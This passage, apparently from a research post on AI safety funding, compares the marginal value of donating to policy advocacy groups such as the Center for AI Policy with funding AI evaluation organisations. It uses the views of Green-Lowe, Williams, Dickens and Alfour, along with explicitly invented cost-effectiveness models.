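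Williams also reports a concern that a poor advocacy group can use up attention that a better one needs. Green-Lowe himself estimates that the average congressional staffer has only 20–30 minutes a year to think about AI, so one bad half-hour meeting could use up all of that time. Williams replies that a good meeting can increase a politician's interest. Representative Bill Foster, for example, came to a CAIP event at which researchers demonstrated dangerous AI behaviour, and has since attended other AI safety events. Both effects are plausible, which suggests that funders should care a lot about the quality of advocacy.

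According to Williams, many funders set a high standard for advocacy, and people in the field often complain of a shortage of good leaders for new advocacy groups. He once thought funders broadly opposed advocacy. After talking to people who knew the funders, he concluded that few did, but that most demanded more of campaigners than of researchers.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has been more willing to take risks. It gave CAIP several grants and offered to match 2025 donations to MIRI (up to $1.3 million) and Palisade Research (up to $900,000). Applicants can ask for part of their grant as matching funds, and the fund's selection process favours those who do, because their grants are expected to bring in other people's money too. The matching offers therefore don't necessarily mean that the fund liked these groups best.

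Green-Lowe instead attributes funders' choices to their staff's biases. He thinks most of the staff come from academic research, feel more comfortable judging it, and may have friends among the researchers they fund. He complains that funders don't use written scoring criteria that might correct these biases. A week before publishing this criticism, he sent it to the five largest institutional donors. Several people replied with corrections, but he thought none affected his main point.

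He may be right about the bias, but missing criteria are weak evidence for it. A funder whose scoring sheet rewarded published papers could favour researchers even more. A better test would be to give the same applications to reviewers with political experience and see whether their rankings differed.

### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP is the best-documented case of a campaign group that institutional donors refused to fund. It held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, with at most ten full-time staff. Its proposed law would have relied heavily on evaluators, because it required private audits of the most advanced models and created a small government office that could block a model if the office wasn't satisfied with the audit.

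In the spring of 2025 Green-Lowe announced that CAIP would have to close within 30 days unless it found more money. He said three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, but this is hard to check because he wouldn't name the offices, citing Washington's conventions. None of those bills passed. CAIP had also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases.

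Donors eventually told CAIP that other groups were more cost-effective. Green-Lowe complained that the donors couldn't or wouldn't say which effects they could get more cheaply elsewhere, or how they had measured this. One reason he heard was that third parties had advised a donor against funding CAIP.

A commenter warned other readers to be careful about funding a group that all the other major funders have turned down, arguing that those funders probably know something outsiders don't. This is sensible advice for a small donor, but several refusals can be weaker evidence than they seem. If four funders turn a group down because they trust the opinion of a fifth, the refusals reflect only one funder's judgment of the group.

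Williams gives some better reasons for not funding CAIP. He says it hired too quickly, so some employees didn't suit their jobs and nobody had certain important skills, such as technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. People familiar with the funders told him these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and he came to give the problems more weight. He also says nobody he spoke to while writing thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

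The case therefore doesn't show that funders would refuse any group that campaigned for strong laws. A better test would be whether they fund a well-run successor. Several people told Williams they would be excited to see one, and he has collected CAIP's internal documents to help anyone who wants to start one.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) has laid off most of its staff and uses a small reserve to review important federal bills confidentially and support a network of volunteers. It says it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000 in all, to restart. Green-Lowe had said that CAIP's main strategy was to have legislation ready for a crisis. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was that sort of crisis, but CAIP had already lost most of the staff who could have taken advantage of it.

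### Should campaigners wait?

In May 2025 Green-Lowe responded to people who thought the community should do more research before campaigning on a large scale. They doubted that anyone knew which policies would help, that campaigners knew how to win, and that the movement had enough senior politicians to lead a big effort.

He argued that people can disagree about which law is best and still agree that any of several would be better than none. At a minimum, he wanted companies to be required to consult someone else, such as an insurer or an auditor, before releasing a billion-dollar model. He estimated that even CAIP's stricter scheme would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. He then supposed that the scheme had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths. Even if a life is worth only $1 million, that chance is worth $1 trillion (0.001 × 10⁹ ×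 $10⁶ = $10¹²).

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Given his other figures, the scheme would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by about one in a million each year.

But a cautious funder may worry less about a law's cost than about whether it would reduce the danger at all. If a law were as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, the expected benefit would be zero. So Green-Lowe also needs to show that harmful side effects are unlikely, and he discusses several.

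Green-Lowe doubts that regulation would drive AI companies abroad, since they already pay high rents and taxes to stay in places like Silicon Valley. A commenter replied that investment could move even if the companies stayed, for instance if a new data centre were built in another country. Green-Lowe also doubts that audits would leave a few large companies in control of the market, because a company that can spend $1 billion training a model can afford $1 million to have it audited. These are good arguments for a modest audit law, but they are less useful for judging a ban on superintelligence, which would cost companies far more and need other countries to cooperate.

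He argued that people learn political campaigning by doing it. Someone who isn't ready for Congress could start with a less controversial bill or in state politics, but writing policy papers would be poor practice. He also argued that waiting wouldn't help campaigners catch the industry unprepared, since Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024.

Green-Lowe also thought sceptics mistook bad luck for bad methods. Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights in the summer of 2001, but dropped it after the attacks of 11 September. Donors to that campaign got nothing for their money, though they may well have made a sensible bet. Green-Lowe concluded that funders should expect more money to improve any campaign's chances. A funder could accept this and still refuse, because the improvement might be too small to justify the cost.

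Green-Lowe thought money could solve much of the shortage of senior people. A recruitment firm will find and screen candidates for a fee of about 20% of the new employee's salary. He also wanted donors to promise several years of funding, because experienced lobbyists often have families and mortgages and won't join a group that may close in six months.

CAIP's history makes this harder to believe. Green-Lowe complained that it took all of 2024 to hire a team of ten, while Williams thought the group had hired too fast. Both could be right if a professional recruiter would have hired faster and chosen better. But a sudden increase in money could equally lead other groups to repeat CAIP's mistakes on a larger scale.

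Green-Lowe's strongest argument for acting quickly was that laws take a long time to make. He calculated that even a bill with massive support in May 2025 might not produce working regulations until October 2027. Since it would take about three years to build that support, he expected a new campaign to start changing companies' behaviour in 2030.

This timetable is a good argument against waiting if the greatest danger comes in the 2030s. If it comes in 2028, an ordinary campaign would probably be too late, and a donor might do more good by funding work that companies can use immediately. Campaigners can answer that Congress moves faster in an emergency. If so, the most valuable thing to fund would be a small group with good contacts and a finished bill, which is roughly what CAIP was trying to be.

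### Can evaluators become campaigners?

Green-Lowe wanted governance researchers, not engineers from METR or Apollo, to move into advocacy. When a commenter objected that technical researchers and political advocates have very different skills, he replied that he had no complaint about technical research. He thought companies would adopt most good technical ideas voluntarily.

To campaign, an engineer who builds mock computer networks would need to learn how to explain the danger to people with no technical background and how a bill moves through a legislature. She would also need to build relationships with people who might support the bill. Green-Lowe thinks beginners can learn some of this quickly, and he estimates that four hours of training is enough to stop most well-meaning people from sounding partisan. Relationships take longer, and a researcher who moves to Washington starts with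 few.

Little training exists for people who want to move into advocacy. Williams counted more than ten fellowships and similar programmes for AI safety researchers, but none that prepared people to go straight into advocacy. Green-Lowe suggested something like debate coaching, in which researchers would practise explaining their views aloud to people who know less about AI or care less about careful argument. He also wanted management courses, because new groups need directors as well as lobbyists.

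Training would do little good without jobs to follow. The British lobbyist mentioned earlier already had the skills and contacts but found only one or two suitable openings in months of looking. Groups can't offer jobs without money, and funders hesitate to provide it until they see a strong team. A donor could break this cycle by promising a good director two or three years of funding before she had hired anyone, but would have to accept that some of these grants would fail.

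Evaluators can also help a campaign without changing jobs. Testifying to the Senate took Painter and Hobbhahn away from METR and Apollo only briefly, and senators wanted to hear from them because of their work there. They might have been less useful as witnesses if they had left to become lobbyists. The best candidates for a permanent move to campaigning are probably policy staff and managers at evaluation organisations, who already do some of the same work.

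### Donors and organisations that did move

MIRI shows that a research organisation can change course. It spent most of its history on technical research into aligning AI with human aims. In 2024 it announced that it no longer expected such research to succeed in time, and that it would put policy and public communication first. The following year it published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its plans for 2026 included a larger communications team, more conversations with policymakers, and research into how governments could enforce a global ban on superintelligence.

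MIRI was able to take up campaigning as a charity, which is more evidence that tax law isn't the main barrier. But it made the change because its leaders had lost hope in their earlier work. METR's leaders think their evidence is useful, so they have no similar reason to stop gathering it. MIRI also kept some researchers, including Barnett and Thiergart, whose papers on the limits of evaluations help its case for stricter rules.

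Michael Dickens, an individual donor, has given most of his recent AI safety donations to advocacy. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), he listed METR among the groups he might fund if he had a lot more money. A commenter replied that this ranking was negatively correlated with their own beliefs, which they had mostly taken from people they trusted. Dickens gave most of his money that year to PauseAI US. In 2025 he gave CAIP $10,000 and planned to give PauseAI US another $40,000.

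Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until somebody proves it safe. He thinks the chance of catastrophe is around 50%, and that nobody knows how to write milder rules that would prevent extinction. He admits that a campaign for a ban probably won't work, but considers it the least bad plan. He also thinks donors have neglected policy and advocacy much more than technical research, so an extra dollar should do more good there.

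Dickens acknowledges that he has no strong argument for believing a pause is the best option, and that he isn't qualified to evaluate policy groups but trusts nobody else enough to do it for him. Neglect alone doesn't make a cause worth funding, since donors sometimes ignore a project because it doesn't work. Dickens partly answered this objection by reviewing the evidence on protests. He became fairly confident that peaceful protests help, though the best studies looked at much bigger ones than PauseAI's.

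Tax law affected his choice mostly by steering him from one campaign group to another. Much of his charitable money is in a donor-advised fund, so he can't give it to political groups. ControlAI was tentatively his favourite 501(c)(4), but in 2026 it accepted only gifts of $100,000 or more. PauseAI US could take money from his fund, and it had hired a full-time lobbyist and organised letters to Congress.

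People at Anthropic could make a much bigger difference. The 2026 forum essay predicted that the company's stock market listing would bring a large amount of new money to AI safety, some of it from newly rich employees. These employees can give their own money to lobbying groups without following a foundation's rules. Those who give shares also have to consider capital gains tax. Gifts to election campaigns are not deductible and do not avoid that tax, as a reader pointed out under an article in Transformer, a newsletter on AI.

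Donations from employees of the leading AI companies are especially unlikely to come at METR's expense, because METR now refuses them. An Anthropic engineer who wants to support AI safety has to donate elsewhere, and a campaign is one option.

The wealth of a donor who works at Anthropic may depend on the company's share price, which a ban on superintelligence would probably reduce. She might find it easier to support disclosure rules, which her employer can accept. Campaigners who take her money also risk being seen as an arm of the company, which is how critics already describe the group that received $20 million from Anthropic itself. That suspicion might hurt ControlAI or PauseAI more than a moderate group, because they want the law to stop Anthropic from building what it is trying to build.

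## How could one more dollar for each be compared?

A donor who is free to fund either evaluations or advocacy still has to judge where her next dollar would do more good. Green-Lowe makes a general argument for advocacy based on how many people a team needs in each role. He aimed it at policy papers, and it works less well against evaluations.

### Green-Lowe's surveyor

Green-Lowe distinguishes core work, which directly achieves a goal, from support work, which makes the core workers more efficient. He imagines a crew with one year to build as many houses as possible on 300 acres. A crew of 1,000 should have a full-time surveyor, because good plans help everyone else. A full-time surveyor would be absurd for a crew of two friends, who will run out of time long before they run out of land.

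Suppose each researcher makes every advocate 1% more productive (an invented number). Then A advocates and R researchers get as much done as A × (1 + 0.01R) advocates working without research. With 1,000 advocates, adding a researcher is like adding ten unaided advocates. With 56, roughly Green-Lowe's count for the United States, it is like adding about half of one. If there are already 200 researchers, adding another advocate is like adding three unaided ones.

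By this formula, the best way to divide those 256 people is 178 advocates and 78 researchers, who would get almost twice as much done as the present mix. A different boost per researcher would change the numbers, but if every researcher adds the same boost, advocates should always make up at least half the team. (For a team of N people and a boost of k, the best number of advocates is N/2 + 1/(2k), or the whole team if that is more than N.)

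The formula assumes that researchers do good only by helping advocates. Green-Lowe ranks work by how many steps separate it from AI developers' incentives. Passing or enforcing a law is zero steps away, campaigning for it is one, drafting it is two, commenting on someone else's draft is three, and theorising is four. He counts a paper about who should develop AI evaluations as theorising.

But running an evaluation is different from writing about who should run it. If a developer holds back a model because of a bad result, the evaluator has changed what the company does without any advocate's help. Good tests can also make a law work better after it passes. Green-Lowe partly allows for this, since he says insurers and auditors might count as core workers if developers needed insurance or accreditation. So by his ranking, an evaluator could become a core worker once a law requires her work.

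### A formula for both kinds of work

A slightly bigger model can include these other effects:

Value = P × V + W

P is the chance that a binding law passes, and V is the good the law would do. W is the good that evaluations do without a law, for example when a bank reads a test result and improves its defences. Advocacy mainly raises P. Evaluations can raise W, can raise V by helping officials catch more of the dangerous models, and might raise or lower P.

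Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. Suppose P is 10% and V is 50. If $10 million of advocacy adds 2 percentage points to P, it yields 0.02 × 50 = 1.0. Suppose the same money spent on evaluations adds 6 to V, half a point to P and 0.3 to W. It yields

(0.105 × 56) − (0.10 × 50) + 0.3 = 1.18

so evaluations win narrowly. If advocacy adds 3 points instead, it yields 1.5 and wins. The two are equal when advocacy adds about 2.4 points, and nobody can measure a campaign's effect on the chance of a law that precisely. ControlAI's guess of a 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year works out at 2 points per $10 million if one year's spending is enough, and less if it takes several years.

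If the law already has a 50% chance of passing, two more percentage points from advocacy are still worth 1.0. But evaluations now yield 3.58, because better tests are worth more when officials are more likely to use them.

| Chance of a law without the extra money | Advocacy that adds 2 points | Advocacy that adds 3 points | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.18 |
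| 20% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.58 |

With these numbers, evaluations become a better use of one more dollar than the weaker campaign when the chance of a law reaches 7%, and better than the stronger campaign at about 15%. So a campaigner who tells donors that a strict law is already likely also gives them a reason to fund evaluations.

The table unrealistically keeps advocacy's effect constant. A campaign may achieve little while most politicians have never heard of the problem, a lot when a vote is close, and little again when the law is almost certain to pass. If $10 million could add 8 points when a law had an even chance of passing, advocacy would yield 4.0 and beat evaluations again.

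### Complements and substitutes

Two kinds of work are complements if doing more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less necessary. This model treats advocacy and evaluations as complements because it multiplies P by V. When P is 10%, a donor who spends $10 million on each gets 2.3, slightly more than the 2.18 from adding the separate results. The extra 0.12 comes from campaigners making the improved law more likely.

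They can also be partial substitutes. If companies respond to bad test results voluntarily, there is less for a law to fix, so a loss in V offsets some of the gain in W. And a legislature that limits how much computing power developers may use can prevent some dangerous models without testing them.

The best split of funding also changes over time. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe writes that abstract research was vital for building the field but has largely served that purpose. This is less true of evaluations, because testers need harder tests whenever models beat the old ones, as GPT-6.2 Astra beat the Zero Energy test.

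In the example, a donor should favour advocacy while a law is very unlikely and move towards evaluations as it becomes likely. Once the law has passed, campaigning for it adds nothing, but $10 million spent on evaluations yields 6.3. Campaigners could then try to strengthen the law, which would also raise V.

But a donor who waits for a law to become likely may start too late, because tests take time to build and a disaster could change the politics within weeks. She should therefore use the chance of a law at the time the tests will be ready. Suppose she thinks P has a one-in-four chance of rising to 50% by then and will otherwise stay at 10%. The average is 20%, at which evaluations yield 1.78, compared with 1.18 at today's 10%.

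### What changes the answer

The value of one more dollar depends heavily on how much others have already spent, because the first dollars usually go to the best projects. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guessed that doubling a year's spending on influence, which includes getting policies passed, would produce only 15% more influence, while doubling research spending would produce 23% more research. If advocacy followed their curve, a second $10 million in the same year would yield only 15% as much as the first.

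Diminishing returns probably favour advocacy at present because it has received less money. According to the summary of Dickens's report for the research group Rethink Priorities, quick estimates suggest that implementation, which includes advocacy, gets less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens wrote that he had not seriously tried to measure the two. The estimate also covers research of all kinds, so evaluations might be as neglected as advocacy.

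Returns to evaluations could also fall because of the technical limits that Barnett and Thiergart describe. Suppose these limits prevent better tests from ever raising V above 60. The first $10 million raises it from 50 to 56, so all later spending together can add at most 4 more.

The time left before dangerous systems arrive also matters. If a law has only a 50% chance of taking effect soon enough, every gain that depends on it is halved. Advocacy that adds 2 points then yields 0.5, while evaluations yield 0.74 because 0.3 of their gain doesn't depend on a law.

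Dickens thinks short timelines favour advocacy over policy research, which he imagined as a field that spends 10 to 20 years writing reports until experts agree. Evaluations can be useful sooner. For example, a hospital can act on the results of a hacking test within a month. Where W is close to zero, as it may be for dangers that only the developer can prevent, having less time reduces the value of evaluations and advocacy equally, so it does not change which is better.

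The comparison also depends on how strict a law must be to do any good. Suppose only a ban on superintelligence would prevent a catastrophe, and that the ban has a value (V) of 500 but a 1% chance of passing. Advocacy would need to raise that chance by only 0.2 percentage points to yield 1.0, while evaluations that improve the ban enough to add 6 to V would yield 0.06. A disclosure law might pass easily but do little good even with excellent tests. Better tests probably add most to laws that let companies continue until a test result is bad enough that the law requires them to stop.

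A weak law is worth more if it leads to a stronger one. Dickens briefly reviewed historical examples and got the impression that this happens more often than not, though he also found cases where it didn't. If he is right, the V of a weak law should include some of the value of the stronger law that might follow.

A donor can move her own gift from evaluations to campaigns almost freely, although losing a tax deduction may leave her with only two-thirds as much to give to a lobbying group. Someone who persuades other donors to abandon evaluations can't control what they fund next. In the example, each $10 million they withdraw destroys 1.18 of value. Even if advocacy adds 3 points per $10 million, about 79% of the money would have to reach campaigns to make up for the loss, assuming the rest did no good.

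Finally, evaluations may do harm. If they reduce P by one point instead of adding half a point, their yield falls from 1.18 to 0.34. If they reduce it by about 1.6 points, the harm cancels the good they do. Advocacy can also backfire, as 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* warns prospective advocates. A campaign with an 80% chance of adding 3 points and a 20% chance of subtracting 2 adds 2 points on average. In the original example, that is enough to make evaluations the better choice instead of advocacy.

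### How Alfour and his critics reach opposite answers

Neither Gabriel Alfour nor defenders of evaluations have put numbers on their views. The figures below are invented to fit what each side wrote in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* and its comments. In both columns, the law is worth 50, and another $10 million of evaluations would raise its value to 56.

| | Alfour | Defenders of evaluations |
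|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law without the extra money | 5% | 30% |
| Effect of $10 million of advocacy on that chance | +3 points | +1 point |
| Effect of $10 million of evaluations on that chance | −0.5 points | +1 point |
| Good that the evaluations do without a law | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Value of the advocacy** | **1.5** | **0.5** |
| **Value of the evaluations** | **0.02** | **2.86** |

In Alfour's column, tests can improve a law, since he objects to testing without one, but evaluators make the law less likely. In the defenders' column, evaluators make it more likely, and advocacy adds less because GenericModel was pessimistic about getting a pause.

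If Alfour accepted the defenders' 30% chance of a law and kept his other numbers, evaluations would yield 1.52 and advocacy 1.5, nearly a tie. If he instead accepted only one of their other three numbers, advocacy would still win comfortably. Changing any one of the defenders' numbers to Alfour's would not make advocacy win. These numbers are invented, and others could give different results, but the example suggests that the two sides should argue more about how likely a law is without more campaigning.

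GenericModel and Alfour would first have to agree on which law they mean. There could be a 30% chance of the kind of moderate law that GenericModel counts as progress and a 5% chance of the ban that Alfour wants. If that explains why their estimates differ, they mostly disagree about V, because Alfour would not accept that a moderate law is worth close to 50.

### Published estimates

We found no published cost-effectiveness estimate covering both evaluations and advocacy. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Dickens (2025) asked whether AI safety has an equivalent of GiveWell, which estimates how much good donations to various charities do. The only comparable effort he knew of was a set of models Nuño Sempere made in 2021. Dickens wrote that anyone making such estimates would have to make up numbers for very uncertain inputs, that readers would disagree about those numbers, and that "changing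 the inputs would radically change the results". He still thought people should make more of these estimates, and offered to make them himself on commission.

The closest published model is by Cook and Corlouer. In it, a single funder controls all the community's money for AI risk and decides each year how much to save, spend on research and spend on influence. Research means the ability to make advanced AI go well if the community fully controlled the system. Influence means how much control the community has over AI development, through personal connections or law.

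They combined the stock of research (R) and the stock of influence (I) into a measure of how prepared the community is:

Preparedness = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The first parameter, γ, sets how important research is compared with influence. The second, ρ, sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is a large negative number, preparedness depends almost entirely on whichever is scarcer. Greater preparedness raises the chance of success along an S-shaped curve. A computer program then searches for the spending plan that gives the highest overall chance of success.

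With ρ at 0.3, their preferred value, the funder should spend roughly half on research and half on influence. If research and influence are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research, because they assumed that influence is more expensive to build and keep. They guessed that influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years and that competition could eventually make it 50 times as expensive as in 2015. If research and influence are very poor substitutes, the funder must spend quickly to build up influence, because the community has less of it.

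Evaluations belong partly in each category, because a new test adds to technical knowledge and its results may give outsiders some influence over a company. The even split therefore isn't a recommended ratio of evaluations to advocacy. Cook also chose the values for the model's 40 or so adjustable inputs himself, and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

The model also assumes that spending on influence cannot delay the arrival of advanced AI, which is what campaigners for a ban mainly want. Cook and Corlouer expected that allowing for a delay would shift some money towards influence, but they thought the community had too little power to cause one for this to change the results much, at least if advanced AI was coming soon. Alfour would dispute that, and he has better grounds than he would have had in 2022 because the Senate now has a draft bill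 that would let the government block unsafe models.

Funders could also ask experts directly. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees which of 14 areas most needed significantly more resources, and let them choose up to three. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, lobbying of companies, and US-China relations. Only 15% of the 58 people who answered chose technical safety research, which came tenth.

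The organisers didn't list evaluations separately in the published results. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, then given them influential memos to read. The commenter guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers replied that many attendees had formed their views earlier, and that some had probably answered before reading the memos.

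Attendees also broadly agreed in their memos that AI safety is now more constrained by talent than by money. If so, a donor may learn more by asking what the next capable person would do in each job than by comparing dollars. An engineer might add far more to V by building tests than to P as a novice lobbyist, while the opposite might be true of a former Senate aide.
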